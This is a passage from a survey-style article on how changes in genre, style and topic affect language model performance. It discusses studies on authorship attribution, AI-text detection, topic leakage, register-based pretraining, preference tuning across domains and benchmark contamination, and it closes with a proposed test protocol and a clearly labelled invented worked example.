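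Dialect can have a similar effect. Koul (2026), in *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing*, used rules to convert 279 factual questions into African American English and Indian English. Claude Opus answered 60.2% correctly in standard English, 52.3% in African American English and 48.4% in Indian English. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell only in Indian English, from 31.9% to 25.8%. Rules may not reproduce how people write, so these figures are better evidence of sensitivity to wording than of how well the models work for speakers of either dialect.

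Systems that search for documents before answering can be more sensitive to wording than those that don't. In *Out of Style*, Cao, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions to be less formal, less readable, more polite or less grammatical. On one set of questions, performance fell by an average of 22.5% with a search step and 10.8% without it. In the worst case, informal wording reduced one search model's success at finding the answer by 40%. But the informal rewrites were about 14 tokens longer on average, with additions such as "I'm kinda curious!", so the extra words may have hurt the search as much as the tone did.

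All these studies change the register of the input, but Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, examined the register of the output. They gave seven open models the topic or summary of a human text and asked for a new text in the same register. They used maximum mean discrepancy to compare the frequencies of 67 linguistic features in the human and model texts. Every model differed from human writers in all five registers. Qwen models came closest for conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest for academic papers and how-to guides. Topics also varied between registers, which could partly explain the changes in ranking.

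### Natural texts from four sources

Rewriting texts gives more control but makes them less realistic. An older experiment used natural texts and tried to keep everything else about the test the same. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a 2016 reading test in which each question is about a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a piece of that passage. They repeated the original procedure on new Wikipedia articles, *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and tested over 100 existing models.

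The score is F1, here the word overlap between an answer and the reference, from 0 to 100. The human scores come from the researchers, who answered about 1,000 questions per set.

| Source of new passages | Models' average drop | Human drop |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 |

These are raw drops in score rather than transfer losses, because there were no models trained on each new source for comparison. The human scores partly make up for the missing comparison. People lost about as much on new Wikipedia articles as on Reddit posts or Amazon reviews, so the new sources were apparently not much harder than Wikipedia for a good reader.

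Miller and colleagues attribute the drops entirely to the source text, because they matched passage lengths and gave question writers nearly the same instructions and pay. But the sources differ in many ways. The Amazon set, which contains only reviews of home and kitchen products, changes genre, topic, writers and amount of editing together. The questions also differ, because people wrote new ones for each passage.

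Differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required explained very little of the drops. The small drop on edited news and the large drops on unedited posts and reviews resemble the gap between news and comments in Gen&Topic. One could separate genre from topic by comparing news articles and Reddit posts about the same kitchen products.

The models date from 2020 or earlier, and the better ones usually lost less. On Amazon reviews, a large BERT model lost 11.9 points and a much weaker model lost 21.0. These drops are therefore a poor guide to how much current systems would lose.

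### Effects of how a dataset was made

The controlled studies confirm that form can affect performance when the subject stays the same. Only two of them, Gen&Topic and the medical probe study, also measured topic. They found that its average effect was smaller than that of form, which agrees with DomainSum's ordering of genre and topic. Neither study compares publishers or authors within a genre, so they don't test where style falls in that ordering.

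Some effects fit none of the three levels. The new Wikipedia test set had the same genre as the original SQuAD and drew on the same list of articles, but scores fell slightly. The choice of articles and small changes in how people wrote the questions could both have contributed.

The probe's drop of 0.21 on MedMCQA is a larger example. Mishra and colleagues reject specialty and register as the explanation because together they account for at most 0.15. They also reject question format, because AUROC stayed at 0.56 when Claude rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions as longer case descriptions and kept the answers unchanged. By elimination, they suggest that the cause is how the examiners wrote the wrong answers.

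Another of their results points to the wording of the answers instead. When Claude rewrote both the questions and the answers of the same 100 items, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.727. The exam and its medical content were unchanged, so they can't explain most of the drop unless rewriting made the wrong answers easier to spot.

Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones when it rewrote the questions. Word count alone distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77 in the rewritten questions, compared with 0.52 in the original MedMCQA. When the researchers trained and tested a probe on MedQA's original answers, where length is also almost no help, it scored 0.653 instead of 0.775.

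About 0.12 of the 0.21 drop may therefore come from losing clues that the rewriting introduced, which would leave about 0.09 for the change of exam. MMLU-medical, also in its original wording, has an average AUROC of 0.653, the same as the original MedQA, which would leave no drop from the change of exam. This calculation is rough because it compares probes trained on different texts.

Mishra and colleagues argue that answer length does not affect any of their comparisons, because they built all the inputs the same way. The argument is reasonable for the specialty comparison, where every question was a textbook rewrite. It is weaker for register, because the length clue varied in strength, and it does not hold for the other exams, whose answers they had not rewritten. Applying the existing probe to MedQA's original wording would show how much of the apparent source effect comes from the rewriting.

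## When a change of topic does the damage

BART lost less than one ROUGE point on average when only the topic of the news articles changed. A summariser can take most topical words straight from the document, so it hardly needs to have learned them. Topic can matter much more when the task is to recognise the form of a text, such as its genre, its author or whether a machine wrote it. The topic should not affect the answer, but a model may learn to rely on it.

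### How topical words become a shortcut

Suppose a model has to tell two authors apart, and in its training texts Ann always writes about football and Ben always writes about cooking. "Goal" and "oven" then predict the author better than any habit of punctuation. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, adds up the evidence from every word in a text:

score = Σ n(w) · log(p(w | Ann) / p(w | Ben))

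Here n(w) is how often the word w occurs in the text, and p(w | Ann) is how common it is in Ann's training texts. If both authors are equally likely beforehand, a positive score means Ann. Say that Ann's habits add 5 to the score of a typical text of hers, and that football words add 20:

| New text by Ann | Habits | Topical words | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About football | +5 | +20 | +25 | Ann |
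| About gardening, which neither author covered in training | +5 | 0 | +5 | Ann |
| About cooking | +5 | −20 | −15 | Ben |

When the topic is new, the model has only the weaker evidence to use, so it will make more mistakes. Swapping topics between authors is worse because the topical words now point to the wrong author. The damage therefore depends on how topics and labels were paired in training, as well as on how different the topics are.

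Small training sets can create such pairings by chance. Imagine 100 topical words that each occur in 30% of texts, whatever the genre. With five examples from each of two genres, five or six of these words would probably occur in at least three examples of one genre and in none of the other. Nothing in the ten examples shows that these words are irrelevant to genre.

### Genre classification from a few examples

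Roussinov and colleagues tested this with prompts whose example texts were either on the same topic as the test texts or far from it. The prompt called the two genres "Class 1" and "Class 2" and asked the model to list at least three differences between them before classifying anything. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The last two columns show how many points each kind of instruction added when the examples were on other topics:

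| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Loss | Gain when told to use genre | Gain with detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 21.6 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 13.6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 8.8 | −1.2 | 1.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 11.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
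| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 10.4 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Each percentage comes from 250 decisions. GPT-4o classified 226 texts correctly with same-topic examples and 172 with different-topic examples. That difference of 54 texts is far too large to be due to chance, and the drops for the other five models were also statistically significant. But GPT-4o's drop of 21.6 points was the largest of the six, and the average was 12.4.

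Telling the models that genre was what mattered raised the accuracy of Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by five or six points, but GPT-4o's by only 1.2. The detailed instructions also listed features to look for, such as formality, sentence structure and use of the first person, and banned any criterion that mentioned a subject. These instructions raised GPT-4o's accuracy to 76.0%, recovering 18 of the 54 texts.

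It is unclear how much of this recovery came from ignoring topic. When Roussinov and colleagues removed the list of genre features, accuracy fell by 3.2 points, compared with 1.6 when they removed the explanation of what counts as topical. These drops are only suggestive because they represent eight and four texts, respectively. The researchers also did not try the detailed instructions with same-topic examples, where the feature list might have helped just as much.

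The experiment also changed two things at once: the distance between the examples and the test texts, and whether the examples of the two genres shared a subject. They shared one in the same-topic prompts but could differ in the others. In one published prompt, an example of the first class is a review of a Bill Bryson book, an example of the second is a diary entry about a child's injured arm, and a test text is a review of a reggae album. "Discusses a book" would separate those two examples but wouldn't help classify the album review. Using examples of both genres from a single other subject, such as health, would remove this mismatch and probably make the drop smaller.

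Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models released after 2024. The results are good evidence that the shortcut exists, but little evidence of how often current models use it.

### Authorship when authors keep to their topics

In authorship attribution, a model picks the writer of a text from a list of candidates. Bischoff and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*, tested this on fan fiction, stories that borrow the characters and setting of an existing book, film or series. They kept the same candidates but tested each author on a fandom (a source such as *Star Wars*) that the training data had never paired with that author. Wang reports that the scores of two standard classifiers fell, naive Bayes from 100% to 44.6% and a support vector machine from 98.9% to 67.4%.

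The naive Bayes classifier used character trigrams, or runs of three characters. These can capture a habit such as putting a space before a dash, but they also capture pieces of fictional characters' names. This resembles Ann writing about cooking, so it is close to a worst case. Fandoms also differ in literary genre as well as subject, so the effect isn't purely one of topic.

A few counterexamples in the training data made a large difference. In another version of the experiment, most training texts had one pairing of author and fandom, but a few had the reverse. When Bischoff and colleagues also replaced the rarer words with placeholders, the support vector machine lost less than four points.

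A new topic seems to do much less harm when topic cannot identify the author. Wang describes an experiment by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues (2009) in which 21 students each wrote in six genres on six topics. Accuracy was 94% when the classifier trained on five topics and was tested on the sixth, but 82% when it trained on five genres and was tested on the sixth. Changing the genre did more harm here than changing the topic, as it did in translation. Every student had written on every topic, so learning topical words would have done little to help the classifier identify the author.

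Translations of the Bible allow even tighter control, because every passage exists in every version. In *Style or Content?* (2026), Liu and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to recognise which translation a text came from. In one condition, the content of the training texts perfectly predicted the translation, as it would if all the passages from Genesis came from one version and all those from Exodus from another. In the other condition, content gave no clue. Wang reports the results, where guessing gives 50%:

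| Content in the training texts | Test where content goes with translation as in training | Test where content gives no clue |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts the translation | 94.9% | 55.3% |
| Gives no clue | 87.4% | 86.7% |

The model that had learned almost nothing useful about style scored higher on the matched test, so a benchmark whose training and test texts share the same accidental pairing would rank it first.

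### Topic leakage in "cross-topic" tests

Benchmark builders often try to block the shortcut by putting some topics in the training data and others in the test data. This works only if the topics really differ. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) call it "topic leakage" when test topics share information with training topics despite having different labels. They used a fan-fiction collection with about 4,000 fandoms to study authorship verification, in which a model decides whether two texts have the same author.

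The first check averaged the embeddings of all the texts in each fandom and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Some splits separated fandoms that a human reader would say share a topic. In one split, *X-Men: Evolution* was in the training data and *X-Men: The Movie* was in the test data, with a similarity of 0.971. *Star Wars* and *Star Wars: The Clone Wars* were also on opposite sides of a split, with a similarity of 0.961.

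They also built a model that used only content words. It masked the most frequent words, which reduced "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" to little more than "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden". On ordinary cross-topic splits, its AUROC was 0.961, almost as high as the 0.966 of a model that used all the character sequences.

To reduce leakage, Sawatphol and colleagues selected a smaller set of dissimilar fandoms. Their method starts with the fandom least similar to the rest on average, and keeps adding the one with the lowest leakage score:

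leakage = mean similarity to the chosen fandoms × highest similarity to any of them

The second factor penalizes near-duplicates. A candidate with similarities of 0.80 and 0.80 to two chosen fandoms scores 0.64. One with similarities of 0.60 and 0.96 scores 0.75 and ranks below the first, even though its mean similarity is slightly lower.

With 70 fandoms chosen this way, the highest similarity between training and test topics was 0.872. The content-only model's composite score, an average of four measures, fell from 0.874 to 0.852, while the character model's fell only from 0.927 to 0.926. Sawatphol and colleagues propose this comparison as a "topic shortcut test", in which a large gap between a model's scores on the ordinary and controlled splits indicates that it relies on topic. The test seems weak, because even the content-only model, which was designed to depend on topic, lost only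 0.022.

The content-only model also kept an AUROC of 0.950 on the controlled splits. One likely reason is that verification offers a shortcut that does not depend on leakage. The model compares the content words of two texts, and if people tend to return to the same subjects, texts with similar content are more likely to share an author. This works even on topics that never occurred in training. Wang notes that in the competition that supplied the data, same-author pairs were closer in topic than different-author pairs. Content words also reflect a writer's preferences, such as "terrific" over "great", so part of the score may be legitimate.

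Controlling the pairs addresses this more directly than controlling the split. Wang describes an experiment on Reddit posts in which Wegmann and colleagues (2022) took a model trained without topic control and changed only the different-author pairs in the test. The model's AUROC was 0.79 when those pairs could come from anywhere and 0.58 when both texts in a pair came from the same conversation. Anyone who evaluates a verification model should probably report both numbers.

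### Genre shifts with length and training size held equal

In *When Writing Style Drifts*, Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026) tested verification on a German fan-fiction website where the same people post stories, reviews and forum messages. They compared a classifier with over 4,000 hand-built features, a style embedding and a fine-tuned version of the 31-billion-parameter language model Gemma 4. The scores are F1, which here balances missed matches against false ones and is about 0.5 for guessing.

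Stories on the site are much longer than reviews and forum posts, and the datasets differ in size. Kiefer and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 500 words per text and 3,640 samples per dataset. These are the best scores for each kind of pair:

| Texts to compare | Original data | Equal length and dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviews | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Two stories | 0.80 | 0.74 |
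| Two forum posts | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Two texts in different genres | up to 0.77 | 0.67–0.68 |

Kiefer and colleagues attribute the lower cross-genre scores in the equalised data mainly to the smaller training sets. Size may explain the decline from the original data, but it cannot fully explain the gap of 0.06 to 0.07 between cross-genre pairs and pairs of stories or forum posts, because all the equalised datasets are the same size. The harder cross-genre task may need more examples, but the difference in genre also seems to lower scores by itself.

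A change of genre between training and test had mixed effects. On the original data, Gemma scored about 0.2 lower on pairs of reviews when trained on stories or forum posts instead of reviews. But on forum posts, training on either of the other genres worked better than training on forum posts.

Equalising length also changed the texts. Reviews average 184 words, so a 500-word review sample joins about three of them, while a 500-word story sample is part of one chapter. The study also controls only partly for topic. Two stories by the same author always come from different works, but both may belong to the same fandom, and the characters' names remain in the text. The study is good evidence that genre matters in authorship, but it can't show whether genre matters more than topic.

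The time between two reviews had an effect about as large as the loss on reviews. The F1 score for pairs of reviews fell from 0.90 when the two were less than a year apart to 0.69 when they were nine to ten years apart. A benchmark that records only genre, style and topic would not capture this effect.

### AI-text detection on unfamiliar sources

Roussinov and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect machine-written text from examples. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write a counterpart to each human text on the same topic and in the same style, so the topic should not have helped with detection. GPT-4o's accuracy nevertheless fell from 82.8% to 65.2% when the examples were on other topics. An instruction to judge only how the texts were written raised it to 85.2%, so GPT-4o had apparently been using differences tied to the topic. GPT-3.5 scored 64.8% in both conditions, perhaps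 because it had learned little from the examples in either.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, fine-tuned RoBERTa as a detector on MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts from ten sources. They report the share of machine texts it detects when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of human texts. This measure is stricter than AUROC and more relevant to a school or publisher, which needs to avoid false accusations.

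| Training data | Test data | AUROC | Machine texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | MAGE | 0.982 | 80.1% |
| Nine MAGE sources | The tenth, averaged over all ten | 0.934 | 58.8% |
| MAGE | IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.931 | 52.9% |
| MAGE | MIRAGE (five mixed domains) | 0.787 | 24.2% |
| MAGE | FAID (academic texts) | 0.718 | 3.8% |
| MAGE | HC3 (answers by people and ChatGPT) | 0.988 | 89.6% |

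Holding out one MAGE source changes genre along with topic, because the sources include Reddit arguments, BBC news, restaurant and shop reviews, and short stories. Shen and colleagues, however, describe this test as isolating the effect of topic. The share caught ranged from 27.4% for the BBC articles to 86.6% for the Reddit arguments.

Moving to another benchmark usually lowered scores more, but it also changed which language models had written the machine texts. The definition of the right answer may change too. MIRAGE counts human texts polished by a language model as machine-written, while a detector trained on other data could reasonably label them human. A new benchmark can also be easier, as the high score on HC3 shows. All of HC3's machine texts come from an early version of ChatGPT, which may be easy to recognise.

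The most worrying result is that when Shen and colleagues held out each source in turn, the detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written. AUROC can be high despite such errors because it depends only on how the texts are ranked. If every human text got 0.97 and every machine text 0.99, AUROC would be a perfect 1, yet a threshold of 0.95 would flag all the human texts as machine-written.

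Each training source contained both human and machine texts, so a topical shortcut is not the obvious explanation. More likely, the detector had learned what human writing looks like in nine sources and did not recognise it in a tenth. Shen and colleagues gave a second version of the detector ten labelled examples of each class from the new source and combined its output with the original's. The average share caught rose from 58.8% to 69.0%, still well short of 80.1%.

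### Predicting which level will be harmful

These results suggest that a change of genre, style or topic is likely to do damage if that property supplied cues in training that the model should not use for the task, or if the new texts have forms that the model has not learned. The swapped fandoms are mostly a case of misleading cues. Dialect and misspellings in Arabic comments are unfamiliar forms, as is the one-line summary of a chat for a summariser trained on news.

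Misleading cues are the easier of the two to look for in advance. Mutual information, which was used to measure how much a web page's topic reveals about its format, can also measure how much topic reveals about the label in a training set. It is 1 bit for Ann and Ben, if each wrote half the texts, and 0 for the students who all wrote about every topic. For verification, the corresponding check is whether pairs of texts by the same author are closer in topic than pairs by different authors.

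If topic does reveal the label, more varied training data should help. In experiments by Sapkota and colleagues (2014) that Wang reviews, each author had four training documents, and spreading these over several topics beat using a single topic in all 24 comparisons. Kiefer and colleagues also got their best cross-genre results by training Gemma on a mixture of genres, but the benefit disappeared when they reduced every dataset to 3,640 samples.

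Deleting topical words is riskier, because topic and style overlap. Wang cites experiments by Sundararajan and Woodard (2018) in which masking names raised accuracy on new topics from 70.4% to 80.3%. Masking common nouns instead resulted in 69.1% accuracy, and on a collection of only film reviews it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points. Whether a cue is legitimate also depends on the purpose. An investigator trying to link two anonymous accounts may find it useful that both write constantly about the same football club, while a literary scholar trying to identify the author of a disputed play would want to exclude its subject.

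Unfamiliar forms are much harder to predict. The students' genres were as well balanced as their topics, so mutual information would not have shown that a new genre would hurt performance more than a new topic. When a large language model's pretraining data are secret, often the only evidence that a form was unfamiliar is that the model did badly on it, so this half of the rule is partly circular.

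## Using the levels to test generalisation beyond the training data

Researchers who test generalisation beyond the training data need to specify whether they mean the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data or the examples in a prompt, because a test set can be unlike one of these but similar to another. For example, SAMSum's chats are very unlike the news articles on which Yuan and Zhang fine-tuned BART, but a large model's pretraining data may contain millions of similar conversations.

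### Where the shift occurs

Hupkes and colleagues call the stage at which the data change the "locus" of the shift, and they distinguish five:

| Locus | Which data differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Train–test | Training and test data, with only one stage of training | An authorship classifier trained on football columns and tested on cookery columns |
| Fine-tuning train–test | Fine-tuning and test data | BART fine-tuned on CNN and tested on *The Washington Post* |
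| Pretraining–training | Pretraining and fine-tuning data | BART fine-tuned and tested on SAMSum |
| Pretraining–test | Pretraining and test data | GPT-4o mini summarising chats from an instruction alone |
| Multiple | More than one of these pairs | BART fine-tuned on medical papers and tested on chats |

The locus limits what a low score can reveal, because an experimenter can measure transfer loss after fine-tuning but often can't inspect a large model's pretraining data. Most of the 619 experiments that Hupkes and colleagues reviewed were of the first two kinds. Researchers who merely assumed a shift were mostly working at the pretraining–test locus, and their share had grown. For example, *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly assumes that its two benchmark datasets are out-of-distribution for the models.

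The taxonomy also places prompts with worked examples at the pretraining–test locus, because the examples don't change the model's parameters. But the examples can also differ from the test texts, which matters for some tasks. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo examples from a standard source dataset or from the test dataset's own training portion. For three sentiment datasets, the choice changed accuracy by less than two points. For questions about CNN articles, examples from the test dataset's training portion raised the score from 50.4 to 56.6. The researchers suggest that such examples show the model the usual length of the texts or style of the questions.

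One way to be more confident that something was rare or absent in pretraining is to pretrain a small model on data that exclude it. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain essentially no typos, and then adds typos to the test stories, controlling the size of the shift by the share of words misspelled. Another way is to test something that hardly anybody writes. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tests models on esoteric programming languages, with mainstream languages as the familiar comparison. Neither method is easy to apply to genre, because any genre with enough texts for a benchmark probably has many more on the web.

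### Why a new label does not make a text new

In 2023, Yuan, Chen and colleagues argued that earlier robustness benchmarks used shifts that were too weak. Researchers often trained a sentiment model on one of two film-review datasets, SST and IMDb, and tested it on the other. The average embeddings of these datasets had a cosine similarity of 0.85. A model trained on Amazon product reviews scored 92.7% on IMDb, higher than its 90.9% on Amazon. IMDb is probably easier because it has no neutral reviews, but the change of dataset clearly hadn't made the task harder.

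The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three test datasets. The training dataset had to be large and varied. The test datasets had to come from different sources and have dissimilar embeddings, and were chosen from the remaining candidates with a preference for those on which the trained model's score fell most.

The last rule makes the benchmark demanding, but it selects datasets for difficulty as well as for shift. The Amazon-trained model scored 89.3% on Yelp reviews and 47.4% on DynaSent, although the two datasets had a similarity of 0.89. A change of subject can hardly explain that 42-point gap. A more likely cause is that people wrote some of DynaSent's sentences specifically to fool a model. BOSS was a useful correction to weak tests, but a large drop on it does not show that genre, style or topic was the cause.

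Another problem with pretrained models is that a test set may have been online for years. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety and security tests, includes a score for "out-of-distribution style" based on 9,592 rewritten sentences from SST-2, a public set of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. Some of the changes are as simple as replacing "do" with "doth". In pretraining, a model may have seen the original sentences with their labels, and it may have learned the archaic style from Shakespeare. Comparing each model's scores on the rewrites and the originals could still measure an effect of style, but the score on the rewrites alone is weak evidence of how a model handles unfamiliar text.

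Searching the pretraining data for exact copies of test items isn't enough to rule this out. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, 2026) looked for semantic duplicates, which have the same content as a test item in different words. For two programming benchmarks, the pretraining corpus of the open language model Olmo contained semantic duplicates of 76% of the test problems in CodeForces and all of those in MBPP.

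Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of some items raised accuracy on *other* items from the same benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, and by 10 to 11 points when duplicates were about as common as in real training data. The gains mostly did not extend to similar benchmarks. A model can therefore improve on test items it wasn't trained on without getting better at the task in general. The size of the effect varied between benchmarks, and programming problems may be easier to duplicate than summaries of chats, so the figures shouldn't be applied directly to DomainSum.

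### Pretraining on one register at a time

The best evidence on how pretraining data affect benchmark scores comes from experiments that control the data. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate models from scratch on different registers of English web text, such as instructions, opinion or song lyrics. An automatic classifier assigned the register labels. Each model had 1.71 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens, with text repeated where a register had too little. The researchers tested every model on the same nine multiple-choice benchmarks, without fine-tuning or worked examples.

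| Pretraining text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best combination, which included instructions, descriptions and opinion | 0.475 |
| Texts classed as both instructions and information | 0.465 |
| All registers in their natural proportions | 0.457 |
| Descriptions of things or people | 0.452 |
| How-to instructions | 0.447 |
| Opinion | 0.447 |
| Narrative, including news and blogs | 0.441 |
| Discussion forums | 0.431 |
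| News alone | 0.418 |
| Song lyrics and poems | 0.358 |

Guessing would average about 0.31, so the range from 0.358 to 0.475 is large. The smaller differences are less certain because each figure comes from a single training run.

The results also differ widely between benchmarks, which the averages don't show. The how-to model beat almost all the others at choosing the right ending for a passage (HellaSwag) and at reasoning about physical objects (PIQA), but it was among the worst on the academic questions in MMLU. HellaSwag takes many of its passages from WikiHow, so the how-to model had been trained on that genre. The narrative model did well on questions about social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder science questions.

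A low average can therefore mean that a model's pretraining data don't match the genres and subjects of the benchmarks. The news model might have done better on tests about news reports, and no benchmark in the set tested what the lyrics model had learned about verse. Myntti and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that leaked benchmark material could be concentrated in certain registers.

These results don't separate register from topic. The news model did worse than the broader narrative model on most benchmarks but better on MMLU. The researchers attribute the MMLU result to news covering politics, business and science. Pretraining on texts sorted by both topic and format, such as WebOrganizer's, could separate the two effects.

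A register that is rare in a corpus can still contain a lot of text. Song lyrics and poems were the scarcest of the main registers in the source corpus, but they came to about 20 billion tokens. Training on the whole corpus would expose a model to far more verse than any fine-tuning set could provide.

### Preference tuning across genres and topics

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, developers often add preference tuning, which trains it on judgements about which of two answers is better. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, January 2026) studied how well the results of preference tuning carry over to another domain.

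Their main test moved from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, which changes the genre and much else. They compared several ways of adapting a model without human preference data for the new domain. One is to mix examples from both domains in supervised fine-tuning. Another is pseudo-labelling, in which a larger teacher model writes new summaries of the news articles, and training treats these as better than the human-written ones.

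The scores below are the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries that another language model, GPT-5-nano, preferred to the human reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a form of preference tuning that makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the other.

| Training | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on Reddit | 59.6 | 36.1 |
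| Supervised fine-tuning on both | 61.6 | 57.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on news | 66.2 | 54.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, on Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on pseudo-labelled news | 95.7 | 83.4 |

The DPO model scored 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit, but it still did slightly better on news than the model fine-tuned on news. Karouzos and colleagues take the gap as evidence that DPO over-specialises to Reddit. The gap is large mainly because DPO helped so much on Reddit, so it is a poor measure of how much the change of domain hurt performance.

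Pseudo-labelled news gave by far the best result on news. To check whether this came from the domain or just from the quality of the teacher's writing, the researchers also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. These are the scores after supervised fine-tuning:

| Pseudo-labelled training data | Tested on Reddit | Tested on news |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 72.4 | 44.2 |
| News | 95.7 | 83.4 |

They conclude that most of the benefit comes from training on the right domain. The Reddit column makes this doubtful, because training on news beat training on Reddit by 23.3 points even on Reddit. The advantage on news was 39.2 points, so only about 16 points were specific to news. Perhaps the teacher's news summaries had a form that GPT-5-nano favoured in any genre. Pseudo-labelling also trains a model to prefer the teacher's summary to the human one, which is close to what the test measures.

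Pseudo-labelling made the summaries much less varied. The researchers generated 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and measured semantic diversity as 1 minus the average cosine similarity between them. Diversity was 0.46 after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit but only 0.07 to 0.08 after pseudo-labelling, except with two methods that train on the model's own new outputs, where it was 0.22 and 0.25. Some consistency is welcome in summaries of one article, but the model also used the same template for unrelated articles. It had learned to write summaries that the judge preferred, but not to write them as news sites do. The template starts with "The article discusses" and continues with what "the author" argues or describes. It appeared in about 10% of the model's summaries and 0.2% of the human ones.

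A second test kept the format but changed the topic, from questions on Reddit's AskEngineers forum to questions on AskCulinary. Most models did about equally well on both. But when the researchers told the judge to penalise answers that didn't suit a cooking forum, the DPO model trained on engineering questions dropped from 61.5% to 57.6%. Its answer to a question about why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, for example, described how they soak up fat and prevent smoke and fires. The first judge had not penalised this style, so part of the apparent success across topics came from the scoring.

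In a third test, researchers trained models to refuse requests about cybercrime and tested them on requests about violence. Supervised fine-tuning on cybercrime left Llama's safety score for violence at around 40%, which the researchers take as evidence that refusal does not transfer. But its score for cybercrime was only about four points higher, so it had learned little that could have transferred.

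### A test protocol

No published study appears to report losses for genre, style and topic side by side for the leading models of 2026. Kiefer and colleagues tested a 2026 model, Gemma 4, across genres and time but didn't vary topic separately. *MultiGhostBench* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which language model wrote a book, has separate tests for unseen genres, unseen models and unseen languages. The steps below combine the better features of these and earlier studies.

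1. **Choose the locus.** Decide whether the claim is about texts unlike the fine-tuning data, unlike the examples in the prompt, or rare in pretraining. The rest of the design depends on this choice.

2. **Fix the test set.** Change the fine-tuning data or the prompt's examples, and score every version on the same test texts. If you can change neither, keep the content of the test texts fixed and rewrite their form, as in the medical probe study.

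3. **Vary one level at a time.** To test genre, use the same topics in every genre. Keep other changes out as well. *MultiGhostBench*, for instance, never changes language and genre together, so that a drop in its language test does not also reflect a new genre.

4. **Match length and difficulty.** Use texts of similar length, and tell every model how long the output should be and what form it should take. Then fine-tune or prompt a reference model with data from the test domain, to allow for its difficulty.

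5. **Use several sources at each level.** One newspaper and one forum can't represent news and forums in general. Even a second pair of genres can behave differently. Kiefer and colleagues listed the 100 features of an author's writing that stayed most stable between two genres, and found that the lists for different pairs of genres shared only 5% to 27% of their entries.

6. **Check for overlap with pretraining.** If the corpus is public, search for exact copies and then for texts with the same meaning. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) describes a way to do this at the scale of a pretraining corpus, by retrieving similar texts and then ranking them more carefully. Its similarity scores can't be read directly as degrees of novelty, and Spiesberger found that training on items with merely similar embeddings did not raise scores, so a person or a second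 model should check the closest matches. If the corpus is secret, use texts written after the model's training data end. Yuan, Chen and colleagues called time the only confirmed shift for large language models. A new news report is still an example of a familiar genre, though.

7. **Report the transfer loss for each level with an interval.** Kiefer and colleagues compared models by drawing test items at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference each time. This shows how much the result depends on the particular test items. It does not cover the choice of sources or the randomness of training, so repeat the experiment with other sources and training runs too.

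### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a summariser on news reports about crime. She tests it on four kinds of text: news reports about crime, news reports about football, forum posts about crime and forum posts about football. She also fine-tunes a separate reference model on each kind. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Test texts | Reference model | Model trained on crime news | Transfer loss |
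|---|---|---|---|
| News about crime | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| News about football | 28 | 26 | 2 |
| Forum posts about crime | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Forum posts about football | 26 | 14 | 12 |

The first loss is zero because the two models are the same. Moving from news to forum posts adds 6 points of loss for crime and 10 for football, so the average genre effect is 8. Moving from crime to football adds 2 points in news and 6 in forum posts, so the average topic effect is 4. The interaction is the difference between the two topic effects, 6 − 2 = 4, which means that changing the topic adds more loss in forum posts than in news.

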